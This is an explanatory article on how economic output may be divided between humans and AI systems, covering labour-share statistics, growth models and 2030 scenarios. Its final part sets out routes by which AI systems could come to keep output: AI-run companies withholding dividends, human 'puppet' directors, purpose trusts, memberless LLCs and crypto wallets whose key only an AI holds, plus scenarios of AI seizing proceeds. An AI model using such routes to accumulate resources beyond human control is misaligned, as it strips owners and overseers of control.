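# Distribution of economic output between humans and AI systems

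## What it means for humans or AI systems to have a share of output

The distribution of economic output between humans and AI systems concerns who gets the goods and services an economy produces once machines do much of the producing. Most people today live on their own wages or those of someone in their household. AI that can do people's jobs makes it harder to live on wages, and transformative AI, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically valuable work without human help, would make it nearly impossible. People would then depend on some other claim on output. A claim on output is a right or an effective power to receive part of what an economy produces, and it can come from wages, ownership, taxes and transfers, or control. Writers disagree about how large the human claim will be and who could enforce it. Some of their disagreements are about accounting, because they use both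 "share" and "output that goes to AI" in several senses.

### From output to income

When a bakery sells a loaf, some of the money buys flour, which is another firm's output, and the rest goes to the bakers, the lender, the landlord, the tax office and the owner. Across all firms, total output, leaving out what firms buy from one another, equals total income. The labour share is the part of that income that pays for human work. The capital share is the part that goes to owners of productive assets, including computers, robots and software.

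Real accounts have more categories than this two-way split, and some categories mix income from labor and capital. DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, written for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, divides each dollar of US gross domestic income for the second quarter of 2026. Workers got 50.4 cents, including 8.9 cents in benefits. After-tax profits, interest and rents made up nearly 17 cents, including 3.6 cents of "imputed rent", an estimate of what homeowners would pay to live in their own homes. Owners of unincorporated businesses got 6.7 cents, which combines pay for their work with a return on their money. Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, accounted for nearly 17 cents. The rest went to taxes, with 7.0 cents on production and imports and 2.8 cents on corporate income.

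Income that is not wages does not necessarily go to capital owners, and the labour share depends a good deal on which total it is measured against. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share for the same quarter at 53.0 per cent, the lowest since that series began in 1947. That series covers only non-farm businesses, about three-quarters of the economy, and includes an estimate of self-employed people's earnings from their own work. After removing depreciation and taxes, DiSalvo and York find that employees get 68.3 per cent of the remaining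 income, close to the level of the late 1940s and below a peak of about 75 per cent in the 1970s.

These figures are compatible. The net share is the better guide to what people can spend, since money used to replace a failed server isn't available to live on. Even on a net basis, though, income that clearly belongs to capital rose from about 13 per cent in the late 1940s to 22.6 per cent, with more than half of the rise coming after 2000. Over the whole period, the share that shrank was the one going to proprietors, many of them once farmers.

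The labour share can also fall while pay rises. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly compensation in US nonfarm business rose 1.0 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent.

None of these accounts has a separate line for AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that it falls within existing asset categories such as software, computing equipment and data. Its earnings therefore count as capital income, even where it does work that a person used to do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for AI that performs tasks as labour does but that people can copy, accumulate and own like capital. If an insurer replaces a claims clerk with an AI service, for example, it stops paying a salary, which was labour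 income, and pays a subscription instead. The AI company uses the subscription to cover its staff, chips and electricity and keeps the rest as profit. Much of the income therefore moves from the clerk to the owners of the AI.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* divides capital income into the normal return (the minimum an investor needs to invest, given the risk) and economic rent (anything above that). If a company would have built a data centre for a return of 8 per cent and earns 20, the other 12 points are rent. Rent can come from monopoly, or from owning something nobody can make more of, such as land or radio spectrum. A tax on rent does not deter investment, because the investor would have gone ahead anyway. Telling the two apart is hard in practice, because a return of 20 per cent may just reflect good luck on a risky investment that lost money for most investors.

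How much of the income from AI would be rent is currently unknown. In the baseline of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the rent paid to AI's owners settles near an eighth of output. It approaches half when AI suppliers gain pricing power and AI-run production also displaces firms that employ people. The baseline figure follows from an assumption that the rent stays a fixed fraction of the value added by cognitive work, so the range measures how much the assumptions matter and is not a forecast.

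### How taxes and transfers redivide income

Governments then redistribute some of this income. To calculate the result for US households, the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) starts with market income (wages, business income and capital income), adds social insurance benefits such as state pensions, then adds transfers reserved for people with low incomes and subtracts federal taxes.

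Taxes and transfers have a large effect on the incomes of the poorest households. In 2022 the average rate of individual income tax was 17 per cent for the highest-earning fifth of households and minus 10 per cent for the lowest. The lowest fifth's rate was negative because their tax credits exceeded the tax they owed, and the government paid them the difference. Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, which provide health cover to people with low incomes, were worth 48 per cent of the lowest fifth's income before transfers and taxes, up from 9 per cent in 1979. Much of what the poorest households gain is therefore medical care, which they can't use to pay for other needs such as rent.

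Taxes and transfers reduced inequality by more in 2022 than in 1979, but inequality after taxes and transfers still rose because incomes before them had become so much more unequal. The top 1 per cent of households doubled their share of income before taxes and transfers, from 9 to 18 per cent. Redistribution would be much harder under full automation. Labour income still makes up most of the average household's income before taxes and transfers in every fifth of the distribution, so redistribution now adjusts a division that wages have mostly made.

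### Income, consumption and control

"A share of output" can mean income received, output consumed, or control over how output is used. Often one person has all three in rough proportion, so everyday speech rarely distinguishes them, but they can be separated. A founder who earns a billion dollars from her company, spends ten million and leaves the rest in the business has an enormous share of income but a modest share of consumption, and she decides what the other 990 million is used to build. A pensioner with savings in an index fund receives income and consumes it, while the fund's managers cast the shareholder votes. Someone on a state benefit consumes output without controlling any, and only for as long as the legislature keeps funding the benefit.

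Korinek and Lockwood build their account of AI and taxation around this gap. In the first of their two stages, labour becomes less important but humans remain the main consumers. In the second, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for purposes that never serve human consumption. The paper models the second stage with a single AI entity that owns all the capital and makes all the spending and investment decisions. Each period's output then goes to the AI entity's own aims, reinvestment in capital, and tax revenue, which makes up all of human consumption.

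In that model, AI systems need not legally own anything. Korinek and Lockwood allow that it could describe AI systems that accumulate resources for their own ends. It could equally describe an industry owned by a few people who already consume all they want and reinvest nearly all the returns in more AI. Humans would then legally own everything, but most would still receive only what the tax raised. A third reading is an AI system that a government or non-profit runs for human welfare, in which case the reinvestment is saving on the public's behalf.

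Reinvestment is not in itself a loss to humans. A power station built this year allows more consumption later by whoever holds a claim on it then.

### Three ways output can go to AI

Most income from AI today goes to human owners. They hold shares in AI companies, chip makers and data centres, and the profits belong to them whether or not the companies pay dividends. For now, if AI "takes" a growing share of output, that usually means these owners receive more of it.

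Capital ownership is much more concentrated than the capacity to work. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain that everyone has exactly one brain, but people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They expect income from AI to be even more concentrated, because training a frontier model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of US households by wealth held 1.1 per cent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026.

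Output could also go to AI-driven institutions, meaning companies, funds, trusts or agencies in which AI systems make most of the decisions about money, regardless of who legally owns them. Such an institution might reinvest everything it earned and never pay its shareholders. Its shares would then have value only if buyers expected a payout some day. Growiec and colleagues start from the present arrangement, in which human-owned companies handle the proceeds of AI, and suppose that managers might later hand over control of the proceeds under competitive pressure or that AI systems might seize it. AI tools already inform many spending decisions, but an institution is not AI-driven in this sense if a human board can overrule the AI's advice.

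AI systems could also hold property in their own name. This has not happened yet either, and it would need a change in the law or a way around it. Growiec and colleagues sketch a "dual" economy in which AI systems respect human property and accumulate capital of their own. The human part of the economy continues, but its share of the whole shrinks toward zero. Inequality among humans might even fall, since the fastest-growing fortunes would no longer belong to humans. Equality between people is therefore a poor guide to how humans as a group are doing. In Growiec and colleagues' harsher scenario, AI systems stop respecting human property, and human incomes become whatever the AI systems choose to allow, possibly zero.

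"AI-held capital" here means assets whose income AI systems control and do not pay out to any human owner, as in both of these future cases.

### The accounting identity and an example

Growiec and colleagues put these pieces into one equation for the disposable income of a country's population. Their version has separate terms for physical capital and AI services, and a tax on wages. Merging the first two and dropping the wage tax leaves

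$$\text{human income} = W + (1-t)(1-z)\,C + T$$

Here $W$ is wages, $C$ is all income from capital and AI, $t$ is the tax rate on that income, and $T$ is the total of equal payments to the population. The important term is $z$, the fraction of capital and AI that the country's population does not own. Income from that fraction reaches the population only if the government taxes it and pays it out through $T$.

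The equation does not specify who the other owners are. Growiec and colleagues remark that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the gains. In terms of its own income, a country that gets all its AI services from abroad is already in the position humanity would be in if AI systems kept the proceeds. This equivalence does not hold for the world as a whole. Foreign owners are people, so their income counts as human income and $z$ is zero, while AI-held income is missing from the human total everywhere. The equivalence also assumes that the government can tax foreign and AI owners equally well.

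Now suppose an economy has an output of 100 after depreciation. Wages are 20, human-owned capital earns 50 and AI-held capital earns 30. The government taxes both kinds of capital income at 20 per cent and pays the revenue out equally to everyone.

| | Before tax | Tax | After tax and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Human-owned capital | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Equal payments to people | 0 | 0 | 16 |
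| **All humans** | **70** | **10** | **76** |
| **AI-held capital** | **30** | **6** | **24** |

In the equation, $C$ is 80 and $z$ is 30/80, or 0.375, so the human total is 20 + (0.8 × 0.625 × 80) + 16 = 76. The tax raises 16 but increases the human total by only 6, from 70 to 76, because the other 10 comes from human owners and is redistributed among humans.

If a total of 76 goes to a population of 100 people, the average income is 0.76, but individual incomes can be much lower. Each person receives an equal payment of 0.16. Someone who also earns the average wage of 0.20 but owns no capital has 0.36, less than half the average income. Someone with neither a wage nor capital has only 0.16. A small shareholding hardly helps. If human-owned capital were distributed as US corporate shares are, the poorer half of the population would collect 1.1 per cent of the 40 in capital income, or less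 than 0.01 each.

If human shareholders also owned the AI-held capital, and output, wages and the tax rate stayed the same, the human total would rise from 76 to 100. The tax would still raise 16, and the worker without capital would still get 0.36.

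## How automation changes the split between wages and capital income

The example economy above assumes a wage total of 20. In a real economy, wages depend on how much firms still need people once machines are cheap and plentiful. A delivery firm with ten drivers gets a lot from its first ten vans and almost nothing from an eleventh. If delivery firms keep buying vans, drivers become scarce, and their pay rises while the return on a van falls. Self-driving vans change this, because the eleventh needs no driver and delivers as many parcels as the tenth.

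Economists call two inputs gross complements if adding more of one lowers its share of income, as with ordinary vans and drivers. They call them gross substitutes if adding more of one raises its share, as with self-driving vans and human drivers.

### A worked example

A standard way to put numbers on this is the CES production function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which Bontadini and colleagues apply to AI capital:

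$$Y = A\left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the general level of productivity. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much production relies on capital, and $r$, which is at most 1, measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. In competitive markets each machine earns what one more machine would add to output, and each worker earns what one more worker would add. Multiplying those payments by the number of machines and workers makes total capital income proportional to $aK^r$ and total labour income proportional to $(1-a)L^r$, so

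$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{r}$$

More capital per worker lowers capital's share if $r$ is negative, raises it if $r$ is positive, and leaves it unchanged if $r$ is zero.

Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income and labour with 60, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With $r = -1$, the ratio of capital income to labour income drops from 0.67 to 0.067, and capital's share falls to about 6 per cent. With $r = 0.5$, the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, rising to 2.1, and capital's share rises to about 68 per cent.

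| After a tenfold rise in capital per worker | $r=-1$ | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| Output per worker | × 1.6 | × 2.5 | × 3.5 |
| Wage | × 2.4 | × 2.5 | × 1.9 |
| Total capital income | × 0.24 | × 2.5 | × 5.9 |
| Return on each unit of capital | × 0.02 | × 0.25 | × 0.59 |

Wages rise in all three columns, even in the last, where labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 32 per cent. With this production function, extra capital never lowers wages.

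Wages can fall when the technology itself changes and machines take over work that people used to do. This resembles a rise in $a$ in the formula, and it can cut labour's share even when $r$ is negative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that when AI takes over a piece of work, the entire wage bill for that work moves to capital, however small the cost saving. An insurer that replaces a clerk paid $50,000 with an AI service costing $49,000 takes $50,000 out of wages and makes the economy only $1,000 richer.

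The same function links income shares to prices. If AI gets cheaper relative to wages, firms use more of it, but its share of income grows only if the quantity they use rises proportionally more than the price falls, which again requires a positive $r$. Bontadini and colleagues caution that income shares will lag behind prices for a while, because a firm has to reorganise its work before it can use AI well.

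### Wages when AI can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages end up if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the supply of computing power then grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can leave at a fixed level. Producing energy, moving goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and design may be supplementary.

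Firms end up using computing power in all bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside it. If AI took over only some of the bottleneck work, its part would grow with the supply of computing power while the human part stayed fixed. The human part would then hold back the whole economy, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable. AI and people therefore don't divide bottleneck work as trading countries divide production, with each specialising in what it does relatively best.

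From then on, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. If replacing her for a day would take 1,000 units of computing, and each unit could produce 50 cents' worth of output elsewhere, she earns $500 a day. A hundredfold increase in the economy's computing power leaves her wage at $500 while output grows up to a hundredfold. When all work is bottleneck work, output is $A(Q+H)$, where $Q$ is the stock of computing power, $H$ is the computing power that it would take to replace all human workers, and $A$ is now the output from one unit of computing. Labour's share is then

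$$\text{labour share} = \frac{H}{Q+H}$$

which tends to zero as $Q$ grows. Supplementary work doesn't rescue the share. People who do it earn less than the computing cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate that work as well.

Better software doesn't necessarily cut these wages. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed for every task, the worker saves only 500 units a day, but each unit now produces a dollar's worth of output, so she still earns $500. Her wage falls if AI improves faster at her work than at everything else. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but people could still lose a lot if AI becomes able to copy their scarce skills with little computing.

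The result describes a limit, and the economy may be far from it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, or roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> for everyone alive. A 2023 estimate for all the world's computers combined is about 10<sup>21</sup>. On these estimates, computing power would have to grow by a factor of between a hundred thousand and ten million to match human brains. The comparison is loose because AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, in which case labour's share would fall much sooner. Restrepo cites a long-run ceiling of 10<sup>54</sup> for computing power, at which point the human share would be negligible under any of these assumptions.

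### Why the income may go to hardware

In Restrepo's model, all income goes to workers and the owners of computing power. AGI is a recipe for turning computing power into work such as legal advice. Once firms know the recipe, they can reuse it for free, but each use takes chips and electricity that could have done something else. If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes the price of AI services down towards the cost of running the models, and most of what customers pay goes to whoever owns the data centres and the power supply.

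This depends on the recipe being widely available. A company with a model that nobody can match could charge well above its running costs, and the AI owners in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* collect this kind of rent. So AI companies' future income depends more on their lead over the next-best model than on how capable their models are.

Hardware owners can face competition too. Jason Draho of UBS, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, thinks rivals could make it harder for companies such as the chip maker Nvidia to keep earning such large profits. If factories can make more chips at a steady cost, the rent would probably move to something slower to expand, such as electricity supply. Restrepo's model takes the growth of computing power as given, so it can't determine which part of the supply chain gets the income.

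### Inequality once labour is no longer a bottleneck

If capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, people's incomes depend almost entirely on what they own. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

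While labour is a bottleneck, the spiral is self-defeating, because a rich family that saves more adds to the capital stock, which lowers the return on everybody else's capital and raises wages. In the $r=-1$ column above, capital owners as a group accumulate ten times as much capital but earn a quarter of their former income. Once machines can do the work alone, this correction no longer happens, and in the $r=0.5$ column the same accumulation gives capital owners almost six times their former income.

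Trammell and Patel accept that, on the historical evidence, capital and labour have been complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the US does not easily replace labour. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Their case for the future rests instead on the expectation that AI and robots will be able to do all the work. If so, it is hard to see what would keep $r$ negative.

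Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. But people hold different mixes. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated supply chain. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income could settle at, say, 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

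Inequality would keep growing beyond that level if some families kept saving or earning more than others. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen, partly because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, where small investors can't buy in. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. New fortunes made by entrepreneurs currently disrupt old ones, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that heirs could inherit. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, and see a global progressive tax on capital as nearly the only remedy.

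Predicting the jump in inequality takes far fewer assumptions than predicting the endless spiral. Once most income comes from capital, today's distribution of shares is enough to cause the jump. The spiral also requires differences in saving and returns to persist for generations, uninterrupted by war, confiscation or heirs who squander their inheritance.

### Weak links and human-made services

Many economists doubt that capital's share will get close to 100 per cent. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe production as a chain of tasks with "weak links". A drug company might use AI to design a molecule in a day instead of a year, but if the clinical trial still takes six years, the drug arrives only slightly sooner. Bontadini and colleagues use this idea to explain how AI could become much cheaper and spread widely but add little to output, if it mainly speeds up tasks that weren't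 holding production back.

Weak links also affect the split between wages and capital income. As automated tasks become cheap, a growing share of total spending goes to the tasks people still do. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share could rise as long as some important goods and services need human work. Restrepo's bottleneck tasks are also weak links, but in Restrepo's model each can be done with a finite amount of computing, so firms eventually automate them all. The two views are compatible for the next decade or so, but they differ on whether AI will ever be able to do every essential task.

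In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects to Trammell and Patel on different grounds. Even if capital replaces labour easily, labour's share goes to zero only if the two are perfect substitutes or capital grows forever relative to labour. Capital stops growing once its return no longer covers depreciation plus the return savers require for postponing consumption. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60 or 80 per cent, an enormous change that would still leave wages as a real source of income.

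In the $r=0.5$ case above, the return on capital falls towards 40 per cent of its starting level as capital accumulates. Suppose capital initially earns 11.5 per cent a year and loses 5 per cent a year to depreciation, as Korinek and colleagues assume, and savers want a return of 3 per cent after depreciation. They stop adding capital when the return reaches 8 per cent. By then capital per worker has risen about fourfold and capital's share is about 57 per cent, so the tenfold rise never happens. With $r=0.9$, the return never falls below 10.4 per cent, so capital keeps growing without limit. Albrecht is therefore right that a positive $r$ isn't enough for a zero labour share, but perfect substitution isn't necessary either.

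Albrecht adds that fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, investors need a return of about 33 per cent to keep buying more, however much already exists. This is a stronger objection to Trammell and Patel than to Restrepo. Chips become obsolete because newer ones do more for the same money, so the amount of computing power can keep growing even if the hardware's total value doesn't. Labour's share in Restrepo's model depends on the amount of computing power, whether that comes from more saving or better chips. Albrecht also describes labour as worthless under perfect substitution, but workers in Restrepo's model still earn what it would cost to do their work with computing.

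Consumers' preference for services provided by people could also hold up labour's share. Albrecht leaves open how far consumers will switch away from human services. Restrepo thinks that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch" and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a live concert or a religious service, where people may be paying partly for a human performer or priest. If so, no amount of computing could replace that person, and Restrepo's assumption that a finite amount is enough would fail. Even then, labour's share would hold steady only if spending on human services grew as fast as total income. If people kept taking one human-taught yoga class a week, for example, those classes would make up a shrinking part of a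 growing economy.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The arguments so far mostly concern a distant end state. Korinek and colleagues model the years to 2030 in a paper that the AI company Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

The model divides US workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62 per cent of employment, and AI can take over or speed up their tasks. AI doesn't directly affect the work of the other group, which includes electricians and cleaners. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly in the other group, which takes time and causes unemployment. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 ($r=-1$), so weak links limit output. But AI can completely replace a worker within a single task.

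All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026. They differ in how much AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it, and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
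| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
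| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for the labour share that can be used to estimate how much weak links matter. With the substantial scenario's values, automation moves about 4.1 percentage points of income from labour to capital, after allowing for new human tasks. Extra spending on the remaining human work moves about 1.2 points back to labour, but a higher return on scarce capital takes away another 0.9. The total loss of 3.7 points is close to the full model's 3.9. Weak links therefore offset less than a third of the loss from automation over this period.

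In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because the economy is one-third larger but labour's share of it is one-quarter smaller. Nearly all the gain goes to capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31 per cent of their wage income, and other workers gain about the same total amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the cognitive workers' loss. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

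Other workers' large gains depend on the model's assumption that there are no capable robots. If robots could do an electrician's job, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and electricians' wages wouldn't rise by a third.

The results also depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. The main scenarios assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting capital. Korinek and colleagues chose this figure by judgement. It is half of a published long-run estimate. It is still higher than the response that five years of ordinary saving would supply, because investors around the world finance data centres and builders can finish them in a year or two.

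If capital responds only one-third as strongly, the labour share in the extreme scenario falls to 41.2 per cent, and the average wage is 9.2 per cent below its path without AI instead of 9.7 per cent above it. If investors supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return, the labour share falls only to 49.1 per cent and the average wage is 30.1 per cent higher. Wages differ because owners of chips and data centres collect much of the gain from AI when these are scarce, while competition between owners passes more of it on to workers when they are plentiful. Whether the average worker gains or loses therefore depends on how strongly capital responds, but labour's share drops by roughly 11 points or more in either case.

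### Whether AI has already moved the US labour share

The two official US measures described earlier put the labour share at or near a record low, at 53.0 per cent for non-farm businesses and 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) calls the preliminary 53.0 per cent figure the lowest in the series, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure for the previous quarter. Both can be right only if the Bureau has since revised the second-quarter figure upwards, so a change of a few tenths of a point means little.

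The longer decline in the labor share is much larger than any revision. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. AI can't explain the first two decades of that fall. The usual explanations are cheaper computing, imports from low-wage countries, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive companies.

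There is more dispute about the past few years. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken considers a falling labour share the surest sign that AI agents are replacing workers, but finds no recent fall. The Bureau counts taxes on production and imports as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them, and tariff revenue has surged. After removing those taxes, Prakken finds that the labour share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022 but has not fallen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The data end in the first quarter of 2026, so they omit the two most recent quarters.

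Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, accepts that labour's share has fallen but attributes the productivity gains behind the decline to a decade of older automation, cautious hiring and capital spending. He says in Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026) that AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer companies, and that labour's share could drop below 50 per cent. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), attributes the decline to workers' lack of leverage to bid up their pay.

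Hindustan Times reports that domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income in the third quarter, compared with an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. Some of this increase may come from AI even if it has replaced hardly any workers, because the companies that sell chips and computing earn large profits from the investment boom. Bontadini and colleagues warn that a few such firms can dominate the national figures, which are then a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs elsewhere. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026) adds that computers and software wear out quickly, so heavy investment in them raises depreciation and lowers labour's share of gross output without making anyone richer.

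Korinek and colleagues' model suggests that national figures can't yet show whether automation is lowering the labour share. Their modest scenario lowers it by only 0.6 points by 2030, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the data. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, so today's figures are compatible even with the extreme scenario.

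## How AI-driven institutions could come to keep output themselves

In most of the models covered so far, capital income goes to human owners. If AI systems decided whether to pay it out, income could accumulate where no human could access it. Current law closes some routes to this outcome but leaves others fairly open.

### Companies that keep their profits

The most direct route is an ordinary company whose directors leave the decisions to AI. Shareholders own the company but have no automatic right to its profits. The directors decide whether to pay a dividend, and American courts rarely overrule them. In the best-known exception, Michigan's Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company in 1919 to pay its shareholders about $19 million.

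Berkshire Hathaway paid only one dividend, in 1967, in the sixty years Warren Buffett ran it. Its shareholders still grew rich, because they could sell their shares at rising prices. Shareholders have less control over a company if they can't replace its management. When Snap, the maker of Snapchat, went public in 2017, it sold shares with no voting rights. An AI-run company with shares like these could ignore most of its investors as long as the holders of the voting shares let it.

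Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires company directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*. But directors only have to oversee the business and can delegate most decisions. A director who signs whatever an AI system proposes without reading it risks a lawsuit for neglecting her duties, but she probably avoids that risk if she reads the proposals, even if she always agrees. Growiec and colleagues list using human "puppets" as one way AI could come to control income, along with gaining legal personhood and acting illegally.

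*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) expects competition to push companies to hand decisions to AI. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. The paper also questions whether people could follow what the AI was doing, given its speed and scale. This explains why a board would hand over operating decisions, but not why shareholders would let it hand over the dividend decision too, since a company gains no advantage over its rivals by hoarding cash it has no use for.

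### Foundations, trusts and companies without members

A foundation has no shareholders to demand a dividend. US tax law requires a private foundation to spend about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year on charitable purposes, and the costs of running its own programmes can count towards that amount. If the assets earn 10 per cent, the foundation can keep half the return indefinitely. Federal law sets no minimum payout for a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. State attorneys general can sue trustees who misuse charitable money, but no individual can claim the surplus.

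A private trust usually has beneficiaries who can take the trustee to court. The trustee has to be a person or an institution with legal capacity, so an AI system can't be one. However, a trustee may delegate investment decisions to an agent and supervise it. South Dakota and several other states let trusts last indefinitely, and some states also allow a trust that serves a purpose instead of a beneficiary. A trust set up to keep a particular AI model running could spend all its income on computing.

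A limited liability company (LLC) normally has owners, called members, but its founders can write almost any management rules. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat the point in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. The law professor Shawn Bayern, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, has similarly argued that autonomous code can already control a legal entity through private agreements.

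Removing the human owner is harder. A founder could write an operating agreement that leaves every decision to software and then resign, but Delaware normally dissolves an LLC that has lost its last member unless a successor joins within 90 days or another agreed period. Two LLCs could own each other, giving each a nonhuman member, though a court might treat the arrangement as a sham. An AI system would also need a person to start the process. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the state's AI commission that an agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies. According to GovTech, she thought it probably couldn't form an LLC, because the state's rules include various "human touches".

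Wyoming and Tennessee have gone furthest in accepting management by software. Both states recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members use code to run them, typically by voting with digital tokens. People usually hold the tokens, so a DAO can still pay its income to humans.

### AI agents that already handle money

Trading algorithms have bought and sold shares for decades, and software agents now shop as well. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that let an AI agent pay with a customer's card within limits the customer sets. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated agents can make a binding contract even if no human reviews it. The contract binds the person who uses the agent, and the money the agent spends belongs to that person.

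Cryptocurrency separates control from ownership more sharply, because anyone with the private key to a wallet can move the assets in it. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. Promoters then sent it tokens that were at one point worth more than a million dollars. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet. If an AI system had the only copy of a key, it would control the assets without any legal right to them, and a court might be unable to enforce an order to return them.

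### A-corps and Delaware's AI company

Arbel and colleagues want the law to cover such agents. They argue that AI agents copy themselves, merge and vanish, so after an accident nobody can tell which agent did the harm or who was responsible for it. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

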